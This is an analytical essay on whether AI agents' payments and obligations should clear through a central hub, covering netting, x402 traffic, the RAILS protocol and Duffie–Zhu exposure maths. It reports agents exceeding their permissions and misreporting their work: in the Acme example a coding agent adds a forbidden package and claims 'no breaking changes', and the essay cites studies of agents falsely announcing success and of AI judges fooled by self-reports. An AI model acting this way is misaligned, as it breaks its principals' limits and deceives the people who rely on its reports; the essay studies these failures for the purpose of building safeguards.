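# Risks of routing many AI agents' coordination through one central clearing layer

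## What a clearing layer is and what one for AI agents would do

A clearing layer is a shared service through which many parties pass their dealings with one another. It records who promised what, works out who owes whom, and deals with failures to pay or deliver. Financial markets have used such services, called clearinghouses, for well over a century. People are now discussing the same idea for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on someone's behalf, such as buying data or writing code. An agent's operator is the person or firm that it acts for and that answers for it. Agents with different operators can already find, hire and pay one another over the internet, and if they do much more of this, somebody will have to keep track of the resulting debts. One hub could do this for everyone, or each pair of operators could handle its own dealings.

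### Three firms and a Friday deadline

Suppose firm A's agent has bought a dataset from firm B's agent for $100, B's agent has bought a software module from firm C's agent for $80, and C's agent has bought market research from A's agent for $70. All three orders have arrived, and the payments are due on Friday.

If the firms settle pair by pair, they make three payments that add up to $250. Settlement is the final transfer of money or goods that discharges an obligation. Clearing is everything between making the commitment and settling it. Here, that means each firm keeps its own books and trusts the others to pay. Until Friday each firm has an exposure, which is what it would lose if another party failed now, before counting any collateral. B would lose $100 if A failed, C would lose $80 if B failed, and A would lose $70 if C failed. If A collapses on Thursday and B had counted on A's money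 to pay C, C may lose its $80 as well. Bilateral netting, which offsets what two parties owe each other across all their dealings, would not help here because no two of the firms owe each other in both directions.

A hub placed between the firms starts with novation, which replaces each contract between two firms with two contracts, one between each firm and the hub. Instead of A owing B $100, A owes the hub $100 and the hub owes B $100. A clearinghouse that works this way, as buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, is called a central counterparty, or CCP. Because each firm now deals only with the hub, the hub can offset everything the firm owes against everything it is due, across all its contracts. This multilateral netting reduces the $250 of payments to $30 paid in and $30 paid out.

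| Firm | Owes | Due to receive | Net position with the hub | Net position if C's module turns out not to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $70 | pays $30 | pays $30 |
| B | $80 | $100 | receives $20 | receives $100 |
| C | $70 | $80 | receives $10 | pays $70 |

If A collapses on Thursday under this arrangement, the hub still has to pay B and C their $30 on Friday. It can draw on margin, which is collateral that each participant posts against its own possible failure, and on the default fund, which all participants pay into to cover losses beyond the failed participant's own resources. If A had posted $25 of margin, the remaining $5 would come from a later source in the hub's fixed order of resources (the default waterfall), quite possibly the default fund, which is partly B's and C's own money.

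The last column of the table shows what happens when a payment is cancelled because the work was faulty, which a hub for agents would face much more often than a hub for bonds. C's $80 was for a piece of software, and somebody has to decide whether the software works. If it doesn't, B owes C nothing, and C goes from receiving $10 to paying $70, even though nobody has defaulted and no market price has moved. A hub that had set C's margin while C was a net receiver would then hold too little margin from C.

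### The 2009 precedent

Governments have already pushed one large market from pairwise dealing into hubs. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts, such as interest rate swaps, that two parties agree directly and whose value depends on some other price or rate. Before 2008, banks and insurers held most of them pair by pair. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and the US government had to rescue the insurer AIG, regulators and rival banks struggled to see who stood to lose what. A year later in Pittsburgh, leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed that all standardised derivatives should trade on exchanges or electronic platforms and clear through central counterparties. By February 2013, central counterparties had cleared about 41% of outstanding interest rate swaps, by face value, and about 12% of credit derivatives.

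It is still disputed whether this lowered total risk. A central counterparty can contain one member's failure because the others keep getting paid, but it concentrates the risk of failed payments in itself, and a bad enough shock would then start there. The dispute matters for agents because the evidence on both sides comes from real crises and balance sheets, which agent markets don't have yet. The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because the G20 commitment covered *standardised* contracts, whose payoff anyone can work out from a published price, while the value of an order for a working software module can't be worked out that way.

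### Record, decide, guarantee

A hub for agents could do three quite different jobs, and each can go wrong in its own way.

The simplest job a clearing layer can do is to route and record commitments. B's agent asks for a module, C's agent accepts, and the hub passes the messages along and stores the agreed terms. Like any central database, the hub can go down, be altered by an intruder, and expose everyone's business to its operator. But it can't lose money on C's behalf, because it only records C's commitments and doesn't guarantee them. If C goes bankrupt, B bears the loss and has only a record of what C owed.

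A hub might also decide whether an agent has met its commitments, which is largely what RAILS, a proposed clearing protocol for agents, attempts to do. Even simple cases can be hard to judge. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes of a meeting that June, describes a shopper who sets a limit of £200 and whose agent finds the product for £202. Someone has to decide whether the sale stands. For a software module, the judge might be a set of tests, a human expert or another AI model, and all of these are sometimes wrong. A bad judgement between two agents dealing directly affects one contract, but a hub that applies a flawed rule to every contract of the same type gets all of them wrong. Anyone who learns how to fool the hub's judge can also do it repeatedly.

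The most demanding job is to guarantee payment, as a central counterparty does. The hub can then lose money, and it can run out if enough participants fail at once. The guarantee also gives B less reason to check A's finances beforehand, because the hub pays either way. Someone at the June roundtable suggested a mild version, with insurance and staking requirements for higher-value transactions (a stake is a deposit forfeited for misconduct) and transparency alone for lower-value ones. Clifford Chance likens the insurance and staking requirements to those of existing clearing systems. The division seems sensible, because posting collateral for a ten-cent purchase would be impractical.

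The jobs depend on one another. A guarantor needs a record of what it is guaranteeing, and it pays out on whatever the judge decides, even if the judge is mistaken. Judging is close to trivial in derivatives clearing, so research on clearinghouses is a good guide to the guarantee but not to the judging, for which experiments on groups of AI agents are better evidence.

Many of those experiments involve an orchestrator, a program that splits a task among several agents, hands out the pieces and collects the results. Inside one company's agent team, an orchestrator does only the recording and routing. It may check the work and send it back, but this is quality control and doesn't change what anyone owes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) places an agent in the financial domain when it can create or discharge obligations, for instance by paying for data or signing a transaction. This test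 includes a crude script that controls a wallet but excludes a very autonomous customer-service chatbot. It also excludes a coding agent that hands bad work to another agent in the same company, because the company bears the loss whichever agent made the mistake.

Gong points out that in regulated finance, a software agent can't become a counterparty without account opening, identity checks and a decision on who is liable for it. The roundtable's participants went further and saw no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent's acts count as those of a legal person. So a hub would in practice have to hold operators liable for their agents' debts, even where one operator runs hundreds of agents that each make their own commitments.

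### What exists in late 2026

No hub in wide use does all three jobs. Instead, several open protocols, which are shared rules for how software exchanges messages, each cover a different part of a deal. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and databases. The Decoder put the number of published MCP servers at more than 10,000 around the end of 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted MCP. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created, handles messages between agents. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, so that other agents can delegate tasks to it. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google wrote, handles proof of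 what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Version 0.2 added payments with no human present, under instructions that the user authorises in advance. A fourth protocol, x402, handles the payment itself.

Industry bodies now run all four protocols. MCP and, since August 2026, A2A belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an arm of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025 to more than 250, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its backers. AP2 has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments working group. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched a separate foundation for x402 in July, with 40 members, after the cryptocurrency exchange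 Coinbase contributed the protocol. Rivals have an obvious motive to cooperate, since OpenAI has warned that agents could otherwise end up in incompatible silos. On 22 November PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) relayed reports that competing AI companies were working together on agent protocols. That fits the pattern of the past year, but the reported work concerns how agents communicate and does not suggest that anyone is about to guarantee their debts.

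Of the three jobs, MCP and A2A help with routing, AP2 produces evidence that a judge could use, and x402 handles settlement. Under x402, when an agent requests a paid resource, the server replies with its terms and the web status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent then signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee, but it never owes the seller anything.

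### How much traffic there is

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries much of this traffic, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for under ten cents. The median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, compared with 73 days in late 2025. Around 90% of the qualifying active wallets received a further deposit within 30 days, which Chainalysis takes as a sign that developers are funding ongoing work.

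*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to distrust the count. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to 23 June 2026, and checked whether the money in each one reached an outsider. In 21.2% of cases it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. A further 63.8% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. In the biggest cluster, one funder supplied 337 wallets with identical sums of $40 or $50, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of its receipts back to the funder. Ling and colleagues don't claim that all the linked traffic is fake, since a platform that holds its customers' wallets could leave a similar trail. But facilitators cover the fees, so a high count costs its producer almost nothing, and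 the researchers estimate that about $355,583 in fees would reproduce the total. The independent part of the $44.1 million lies between $188,000 and $20.3 million.

This undercuts the Chainalysis reading of fast spending and repeat deposits, because wallets that one operator keeps topping up would show both. The totals are also surprisingly close, given that Chainalysis counted into the third quarter and Ling and colleagues stopped in June. The two may differ in what they count as x402. If they count roughly the same things, the total grew little over the summer, and participants in the June roundtable had already heard that volumes had "materially tapered off". Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, still expects exponential growth.

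The pattern of payments matters more to a clearing hub than their volume. Ling and colleagues found that two wallets almost never pay each other in both directions and that hardly any money passes along chains of wallets. Circles like the one in the three-firm example, where A owes B, B owes C and C owes A, barely exist. x402 also takes payment at each purchase, so debts don't build up. Today's visible agent payments would therefore give a hub almost nothing to net and very little to guarantee. Longer, more expensive jobs done on credit, such as a week of software work, would change that, and they may already be billed through ordinary invoices that no blockchain records.

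Agent payments are already concentrated, even though their volume is still small. The largest facilitator handles 63.5% of x402 payments on Base, and the largest on Solana, the other blockchain that Ling and colleagues examined, handles 67.7%. On the paying side, the top 112 wallets account for half of the payments on Base, but so do the top three operators. *Agentic Payments*, published by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, in September 2026, found that payments by agents had only a small share of the market and were mostly at an early stage. It also found that the technical architecture already tended to concentrate on a few protocols, interfaces or platforms, with dependence on providers outside Europe, and it listed herd behaviour among similar agents as a possible systemic risk. One facilitator or platform could gradually come to record everyone's dealings, and later take on the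 judging or the guarantees, without anyone having asked whether it should.

### The argument for building it on purpose

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies by whether they were designed or arose unplanned, and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. It warns that the present course is likely to produce a vast, permeable economy that nobody planned. Its example of the danger is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that automated trading programs are thought to have set off. Agents act too fast for people to step in, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. No single company can put them in place, because how tightly the agent economy connects to the human one depends on what everybody does.

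The paper proposes shared systems for this: auctions to divide scarce resources, verifiable credentials so that agents can trust one another, and perhaps a separate currency to insulate ordinary money from agent markets. It also describes an economy in which a hub would have far more to do than it would in x402 today. For example, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday flat, and one gives way in return for a payment, which it then spends to win another request for its user. Millions of bargains like this, made partly on credit, would produce the criss-crossing debts that multilateral netting is good at reducing.

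I find the case for designing something in advance persuasive, but it stops well short of a single hub.

Tomašev and colleagues favour partly isolated markets, so that a crisis in one does not spread to the rest. A hub that clears for all of those markets would reconnect them, because a failure in one could draw on a default fund that participants in the others had paid into. Someone could accept the paper's whole argument and still prefer several hubs, or common standards with no hub.

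Choosing between a hub and pairwise dealing means comparing their risks, and the three firms show why this is harder than it looks. When A collapses in the pairwise arrangement, B is owed $100 that A can't pay. With the hub, the shortfall is only $30, because the hub's netting first uses the $70 that C owes A for the market research to cover B. In the pairwise case, A's administrator would collect that $70 and share it among all of A's creditors, including its bank and its landlord, so part of B's gain is a loss to the other creditors. Another part looks like a real reduction in loss, because B gets its money and can pay C, which stops the chain of failures. The comparison therefore has to establish, for any given set of commitments and failures, how much of the risk one hub removes and how much it only moves to somebody else.

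## How a proposed agent clearing protocol decides what is owed

In the three-firm example, C went from receiving $10 to paying $70 because its software module didn't work. A hub can't determine by arithmetic whether the module works, so somebody has to compare it with what B ordered and reach a decision that both firms will accept. The most explicit design for this job is *RAILS*, a clearing protocol that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, of the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, published in June 2026.

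In RAILS, the clearing hub compares a contract with the evidence of what an agent did, then rules on whether the agent met the contract, who was at fault, how large the loss was and what should happen to the money. This is a narrower meaning of "clearing" than in finance, since the hub doesn't net debts or step in between buyer and seller. Payment systems mostly don't address these questions. In one example from de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, a shopper wants a 100-watt laptop charger for no more than $60, and the shopper's agent buys a 65-watt one for $45 from an approved shop. The shopper has the wrong charger, but the card network has nothing to reverse because the agent had permission to pay, the payment went through, and the shop shipped what the agent ordered.

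### A $1,500 bug fix

The paper's main case is a software job. Acme Corp runs a payments service with a bug that charges a customer twice when the same notification arrives twice within five seconds. Acme hires a coding agent called coder-v2 through an online marketplace to fix the bug within 24 hours for $1,500. The agent's side posts $500 of collateral, which in practice its operator would have to provide.

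Before any work starts, both sides sign a machine-readable contract, the Obligation Object, and the marketplace signs as a witness. The contract describes the bug and limits the agent to one folder of code. It forbids the agent from adding third-party software without approval and from merging its changes into the main version. The existing tests must still pass, the agent must write a new test for the duplicate notification, and an Acme engineer must approve the result. The contract also names six verifiers, allows 24 hours for appeals, and sets an "admissibility floor", the weakest kind of evidence on which the hub may move money.

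An exposure score determines how much checking and collateral a job needs. The score rises with the money at stake, the agent's authority, the vagueness of the task, the difficulty of undoing the agent's actions, the sensitivity of the field and the agent's record of past trouble. In the lowest of four bands, one automatic check is enough, payment is instant and nobody posts collateral. In the highest band, several verifiers and a human arbiter examine the work, payment is delayed and collateral covers the full amount. A central counterparty similarly asks for more margin on riskier positions, but RAILS can also respond to risk with more checks and longer delays. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan put Acme's contract in the second-lowest band, although its six verifiers, one of them human, seem closer to what the top band requires.

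### Grading the evidence

The agent fixes the bug and writes the new test, and all the tests pass. But it also installs a small third-party package without asking, which the contract forbids. Its closing report reads, "Issue resolved, no breaking changes."

The evidence then goes into a file called the Evidence Envelope, where every item carries one of six labels.

| Class | Meaning | In Acme's case |
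|---|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's unsupported word | The closing report |
| SIGN | A statement under the agent's digital signature, which shows who made it but not that it is true | None |
| WIT | A signed statement from a third-party witness | The Acme engineer's approval |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result | None |
| ATT | A record from protected hardware that can prove which program ran | Code changes, test log, security scan, package list |
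| PROOF | A mathematical proof that a computation was correct | None |

In symbols, the order is SELF ⪯ SIGN ⪯ {WIT, REC} ⪯ ATT ⪯ PROOF. WIT and REC are not ranked against each other because a witness reports seeing an event, while a receipt shows that a system processed a transaction, and neither is plainly better. The labels involve some judgement, since the engineer's approval counts as third-party evidence even though the engineer works for one of the two parties. Acme's contract requires at least ATT to release the fee, so a human approval alone can't trigger payment.

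### The fooled judge

Each verifier returns a verdict, a confidence level and a list of the evidence it relied on. One of the six is an AI judge, a language model that reads the material and gives an opinion on whether the agent did the job.

| Verifier | Evidence it relied on | Weakest class | Verdict | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope check | Code changes | ATT | Pass | Yes |
| Dependency check | Code changes, package list | ATT | Fail | Yes |
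| Test receipt check | Test log, security scan | ATT | Pass | Yes |
| AI judge | Code changes, task description, agent's report | SELF | Pass | No |
| Authority check | Code changes | ATT | Pass | Yes |
| Human reviewer | Code changes | ATT | Pass | Yes |

The AI judge has the code changes in front of it, including the new package, but it believes the agent's report. The hub gives its verdict no weight, under this rule:

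weightᵢ = Wᵢ × 1[cls(Bᵢ) ⪰ φ_O]

Here Wᵢ is verifier i's reliability score, based on its track record. Bᵢ is the evidence it relied on, cls(Bᵢ) is the class of the weakest item in that evidence, and φ_O is the contract's floor. The bracketed term equals 1 if the weakest item meets the floor and 0 if it doesn't. Because the judge used the agent's own report, all of its evidence is classed as SELF and its weight drops to zero. Adding more weak evidence doesn't help, because items below the floor can't combine to meet it.

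This mechanism is neat, but an ordinary automatic rule, the dependency check, caught the forbidden package by finding a new entry in the package list. Four of the five verifiers that still count passed the work, including an engineer who read good evidence but overlooked the package. By default, RAILS combines verdicts by weighted majority, so the single failing verdict would lose unless the dependency check carried far more weight than the others. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan record a breach anyway because, they say, the check "fires unambiguously", which in effect gives a hard rule a veto. With that veto, the AI judge's vote would not have changed the result even if the hub had counted it. How the verdicts are combined therefore matters at least as much here as the floor does.

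### Paying $1,300

The hub separately finds that the agent did the task and that it broke the rules. It assigns the fault to coder-v2 and puts the loss at $200, the cost of an engineer's time to remove the package. It then sends a settlement instruction to an escrow service, which releases $1,300 of the fee, withholds $200 and holds the $500 collateral until the appeal period ends. The agent's Clearing Passport, a record of its past jobs, gains one completed obligation and one violation.

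The result is provisional for 24 hours. If either side appeals, the case goes back to the verifiers with any new evidence, and the hub must issue a new decision. The payment becomes final if nobody appeals, the evidence met the floor, the hub's confidence was high enough and no conflict between verifiers remains open. This assumes that the payment system can hold or reverse money. Where payment is instant and irreversible, the hub can still assign fault and estimate the loss, but it can't get the money back.

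When the verifiers can't agree with enough confidence, a human arbiter adds one more vote, which is subject to the same confidence floor. If that doesn't settle the case, the hub marks the job unverifiable and issues no payment instruction. Somebody else then has to decide who keeps the escrowed fee, so an agent that did good work may go unpaid.

Tests of agents give good support for the split between doing the task and obeying the rules. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had three AI models handle simulated airline and retail customers. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes included a violation, such as a breach of company policy or a false statement to the customer. A hub that looked only at the result would have paid in full for those runs. The range is rough because GPT-5 did much of the grading and was also one of the three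 models tested.

### What the protocol guarantees

RAILS has one formal guarantee, which its authors call soundness: no financially material settlement rests on evidence below the floor that the parties chose. In symbols:

Emit(S) ⟹ cls(B) ⪰ φ_O

The hub emits a settlement instruction S only if the class of the evidence B behind it is at least the floor φ_O. For a whole decision, cls(B) is the strongest class among the surviving verifiers, so the protection comes mainly from the earlier step, in which the hub discards any verifier that relied on evidence below the floor.

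The guarantee holds only if the hub put each piece of evidence in the right class, the signed contract contains the floor the parties meant to set, and the verifiers honestly declared what they relied on. The last condition is hard for a language model to meet, since the model may not be able to tell which part of a long file swayed it.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that the proof follows immediately from the definitions. The rule forbids settlement on weak evidence, so none occurs. They also acknowledge that the proof does not show whether a verdict is right. In the case of the engineer who missed the package, the verdict was wrong, but it rested on ATT evidence and counted in full.

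### What the tests measured

The main test used 180 synthetic cases in which an agent claimed to have finished a job. The researchers knew which jobs were defective and wrote the reports so that the text did not reveal the defects. Nine AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, as they stood on 4 June 2026, first judged the cases alone and then served as one verifier inside RAILS.

Judging alone, the models passed between 0 and 96.7% of the defective jobs backed only by the agent's own word. Mistral Large passed 86.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 43.3%, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96.7%, so the choice of vendor doesn't determine how much defective work a judge passes. Four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, passed no defective work, but they approved only 41.7 to 50% of the sound work. Every judge that approved more than 70% of the sound work also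 passed at least 43.3% of the defective work.

Inside RAILS, no defective work passed with any of the nine models. The contracts required attested evidence and these jobs came with only a self-report, so the hub refused them regardless of the model's judgment. Replacing the model with a coin toss would have given the same result, as long as the verifier honestly declared its basis. A fixed minimum for evidence also refuses every sound job that arrives with equally weak evidence. The four cautious models had a milder version of this problem. On pairs of good and bad jobs with identical wording, they turned down the honest agent as often as the dishonest one.

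The floor can also discard useful information. In one group of cases, an informal, unsigned note revealed the defect, but RAILS ignored it and declared the jobs unverifiable. Claude Opus 4.8 read the note and caught the defect in all but one case, while GPT-5.5 let half of the jobs through. Refusing to pay was the safe answer for these jobs, but the hub refused without identifying the defect.

To clear more jobs, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan scaled the evidence floor to each job's stakes. They ran this policy on a separate simulated population of jobs worth between $1 and $100,000. Small jobs could settle on signed evidence, and 40.7% of all jobs cleared, compared with none under a fixed floor. Jobs accounting for 99.9% of the total value still needed attested evidence or better.

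The 40.7% figure is less informative than it looks, because the simulation made every tenfold range of values equally common. It had as many jobs between $1 and $10 as between $10,000 and $100,000. With that distribution, 40% of the jobs are worth less than $100, and together they hold about 0.1% of the money. Those figures are so close to the reported ones that 40.7% is probably just the share of jobs below the value, slightly above $100, where the policy relaxed its floor. A market of ten-cent payments, like most of x402 today, would clear almost entirely. Some defective work also gets through under this policy, because a signed report can still be false. The soundness property still holds, but only because the floor for small jobs is lower.

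In a final test, about 1.23 million simulated attack events against the hub produced no settlement below the floor. The authors call these "conformance results rather than discoveries", which seems right, since they show that the software follows the rule.

### When the evidence is good and the judge is not

The floor only filters evidence, so the quality of a RAILS decision depends on how well the verifiers interpret what is left. All nine models caught every defect when an attested log named the failing tests, but such a log leaves them little to judge.

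*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines a harder situation, in which an agent announces success although the database shows that it failed. In simulated airline and retail customer service, this happened in 45 to 48% of all failures. Five AI judges tried to identify these false successes and were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.64, even with the full task specification. Removing the agent's closing message, a step consistent with RAILS's approach, raised the best judge's score from 0.58 to 0.64.

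In Advani's second benchmark, the judges saw only a log of the agent's calls to other software and had to tell false successes from failures the agent had admitted. The best judge scored 0.54, barely better than chance. A hub could attest a log like that, and RAILS would then give full weight to a judge that relied on it. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. A simple statistical classifier did do better. By flagging a tenth of the customer-service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, which is too many for a system that withholds people's pay.

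Fixed checks are more dependable where they exist. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a fixed check and an AI judge with human graders on 120 computer tasks. The fixed check, a hand-written program that inspected the application's state, agreed with the graders on 113 tasks, and the AI judge agreed on 95. But if a fixed check can settle whether the work is good, the client can run it, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan concede that clearing then adds little. The hub is most useful for work that no fixed check can settle, and for that work it has to rely on people and AI judges.

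*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that adding an AI judge built on a different model helps only if its errors differ from the worker's, and that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker didn't use. The chance of paying for bad work is the chance that the work is bad times the chance that the judge accepts bad work. If 5% of jobs are defective and the judge passes 43.3% of those, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, about 2.2% of all jobs are defective but still paid for, and a second judge that makes the same mistakes would not lower that share.

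Good evidence may also be scarce outside software. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, October 2026), which shares authors with the RAILS paper, examined four large online merchants in depth. It found that, before purchase, every term an agent could pin down rested only on the agent's own record, which is SELF, the lowest class of evidence. In a wider check of 330 merchants with online stores, simple rules could work out the full price, including tax and shipping, at only 18. The in-depth sample is tiny, and the study didn't examine checkout, which might produce better records. Still, a hub with a strict minimum for evidence would have to refuse many disputes about what a web page promised. Merchants could fix this by signing their offers. Otherwise the clearing layer would have to supply the evidence, for instance by arranging for an independent witness to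 capture the page, and would then control part of the record as well as the ruling.

### Deciding without bearing the losses

RAILS makes rules as a central counterparty does, but doesn't back them with money. The hub decides how much margin each job needs, which verifiers run, when an agent forfeits its collateral and when a payment becomes final. It leaves holding funds and absorbing losses that collateral doesn't cover to payment networks, escrow services and schemes such as the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposed set of rules for escrow and claims.

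Because the hub guarantees nothing, it can't go bankrupt when its participants default. But this also creates a danger, since whoever sets the margin doesn't lose money when it is too low. Suppose the unapproved package had contained malicious code and cost Acme $20,000. Acme could withhold the $1,500 fee and claim the $500 of collateral, but Acme or its insurer would have to absorb the remaining $18,000. The soundness property would still hold, because it doesn't cover whether the margin is adequate or whether penalties fall on the party that was really at fault.

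The power to decide what is owed could also become concentrated in one company. Evolutionairy AI's RAILS Score is the verifier that runs by default on every piece of work, and it determines which jobs get a closer look. The company's public ratings of AI models would feed the reliability scores that weight other verifiers' votes. The same firm could rate the models, score their work and rule on the resulting claims. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe the clearing function as neutral, and the specification doesn't require everyone to use one hub, since the contracting parties choose the verifiers and the floor. But a default that has to work in real time on every small job would be hard to replace once many marketplaces had built around it.

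An error in a shared judge's rules affects every participant, and in RAILS it also affects later jobs. If the dependency check misreads a certain type of package list, a mistaken violation goes into the agent's passport. That violation raises the exposure score for the agent's next job, which in turn raises the collateral that the next client's contract requires. Payments are final once the appeal period has passed, and the paper does not specify who could challenge them after that.

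The guarantee doesn't cover several other failures. The hub may be down when a payment is due. Someone could quietly drop a verifier from the rotation without the guarantee exposing it, and who admits verifiers is still an open governance question. The contract itself may also be wrong. If the shopper's agent had written "65 watts" into the obligation, the charger would have passed every check.

In the *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a rival design for refundable purchases paid for in stablecoins, each seller's own order system determines whether the seller delivered and how much the buyer can get back. An outside arbiter is optional. A faulty order system at one hotel therefore harms only that hotel's guests. The drawback is that the hotel judges its own case, and a guest who disagrees may have no one to appeal to. A neutral hub is meant to solve this problem.

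## When one hub lowers exposure by netting, and when it raises it

Once somebody has ruled on what each firm owes, a hub can offset the debts. Offsetting reduced $250 of payments to $30 for the three firms with the Friday deadline. If a hub clears everything its participants owe one another, netting can't raise their total exposure. But a hub that clears only part of their business can raise it, because it takes away contracts that pairs of participants were already offsetting between themselves.

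*Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2009) illustrates both effects with derivatives dealers. In one example, three dealers trade credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, with each other. Dealer A would lose $100 million if B failed, B would lose the same amount if C failed, and C would lose the same amount if A failed. If a hub clears these swaps, it owes each dealer $100 million and each dealer owes it $100 million, so the exposures cancel.

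The other example has only two dealers but two kinds of contract. B owes A $100 million on credit default swaps, and A owes B $150 million on interest rate swaps, which exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. As long as the dealers net everything together, the worst case is that A fails and B loses $50 million. If a hub takes over only the credit default swaps, B owes its $100 million to the hub and can no longer subtract it from what A owes. B then loses $150 million if A fails. A also has a $100 million claim on the hub, whereas before it had no net claim on anyone.

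### The break-even point

Real markets contain both circles and two-way pairs, so Duffie and Zhu built a model to see which effect is larger. It has N participants who deal with one another in K classes of business. For dealers, a class might be credit default swaps, and for agent operators it might be datasets or software work. The symbol Xᵢⱼᵏ stands for the amount participant i would lose on class k if participant j failed, before netting and collateral. It is negative if i owes j.

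The basic model assumes that every participant deals with every other in every class. Each X follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, so i is as likely to be j's creditor as its debtor. All positions have the same standard deviation, σ, which measures their typical size, and they are independent across classes and across pairs of participants.

Only positive amounts count as exposure, because a participant loses nothing when a party it owes money to fails. With negative amounts counted as zero, a normally distributed position with mean zero and standard deviation s has an average exposure of s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Independent positions partly offset each other, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number.

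Before the hub arrives, each participant nets K classes with each of its N − 1 partners. Its average total exposure is

(N − 1) × √K × σ/√(2π)

When a hub takes over one class, K − 1 classes stay behind with each partner. The N − 1 positions in the cleared class merge into one position with the hub, whose standard deviation is σ√(N − 1). The average total becomes

[(N − 1) × √(K − 1) + √(N − 1)] × σ/√(2π)

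The hub lowers exposure if this second total is smaller than the first, which requires

(N − 1) × (√K − √(K − 1)) > √(N − 1)

On the left is the exposure to partners that disappears, and on the right is the new exposure to the hub. Since √K − √(K − 1) equals 1/(√K + √(K − 1)), the condition is the same as

√K + √(K − 1) < √(N − 1)

and solving for K gives

K < N²/(4(N − 1))

In a large market the right-hand side is close to N/4, so a hub that clears one class needs about four participants for every class they deal in before it lowers exposure. That means at least 7 participants with two classes and at least 15 with four. The threshold is this high because moving one class to the hub removes little of the exposure between two partners. A fourth class, for example, adds only about 27% of the exposure it would create on its own, since the other three offset the rest, so moving it to the hub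 removes only that 27%.

### Twelve operators and four services

With 12 operators, a hub that clears one kind of service lowers exposure only if their agents trade fewer than 144/44, or about 3.3, kinds in total. If the agents trade four kinds, the hub should raise exposure. The same formulas cover hubs that clear more than one kind of service.

| Services cleared | Exposure per operator with a separate hub for each cleared service | Exposure per operator with one hub for all cleared services |
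|---|---|---|
| None | 8.78 | 8.78 |
| One | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Two | 8.85 | 8.08 |
| Three | 8.36 | 6.68 |
| Four | 5.29 | 2.65 |

Clearing one service does little harm, and most of the gain comes at the end. With separate hubs, operators are still worse off after two services have moved than they were at the start, and the fourth move alone brings about 88% of the total improvement. Operators therefore have little reason to join early, which is a problem for anyone who plans to build a clearing layer one service at a time.

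In this model, dividing equal services among separate hubs multiplies each operator's exposure by the square root of the number of hubs, so four hubs leave an operator with twice the exposure that one hub does. Exposure rises because what an operator is owed at the data hub can't offset what it owes at the code hub. If several hubs make the system safer in other ways, that benefit comes with less netting.

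Splitting one service between two competing hubs also reduces netting. In 2009, American and European regulators were considering seven rival proposals for clearing credit default swaps. Duffie and Zhu proved that, for two equal groups of dealers, one hub is better than two whenever one hub lowers exposure. For example, if 12 operators trade only two services and net in pairs, each has an exposure of 6.21. One hub for one of the services lowers this to 5.71, but splitting that service between two hubs with six members each raises it to 6.27.

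The total also doesn't show how exposure is distributed. In the pairwise arrangement, an operator's exposure of 8.78 is spread over 11 partners at about 0.80 each, while the hub alone owes the whole 2.65. Total exposure falls by 70%, but an operator's largest single exposure more than triples. Even the hub that clears only one service becomes every operator's largest debtor, at 1.32. Duffie and Zhu warn that any reduction in average exposure comes with this kind of concentration.

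Their measure gives a dollar owed by the hub the same weight as a dollar owed by anyone else. This may overstate the risk from a well-capitalised hub, although they also point out that a hub's failure would do far more damage than a dealer's. The weighting matters a great deal in the example because the loss there is narrow. Clearing one service would break even in expected losses if the hub were just 11% less likely to fail than an average operator and creditors recovered the same share from either. The measure also leaves out chains of failure.

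### Operators with few partners

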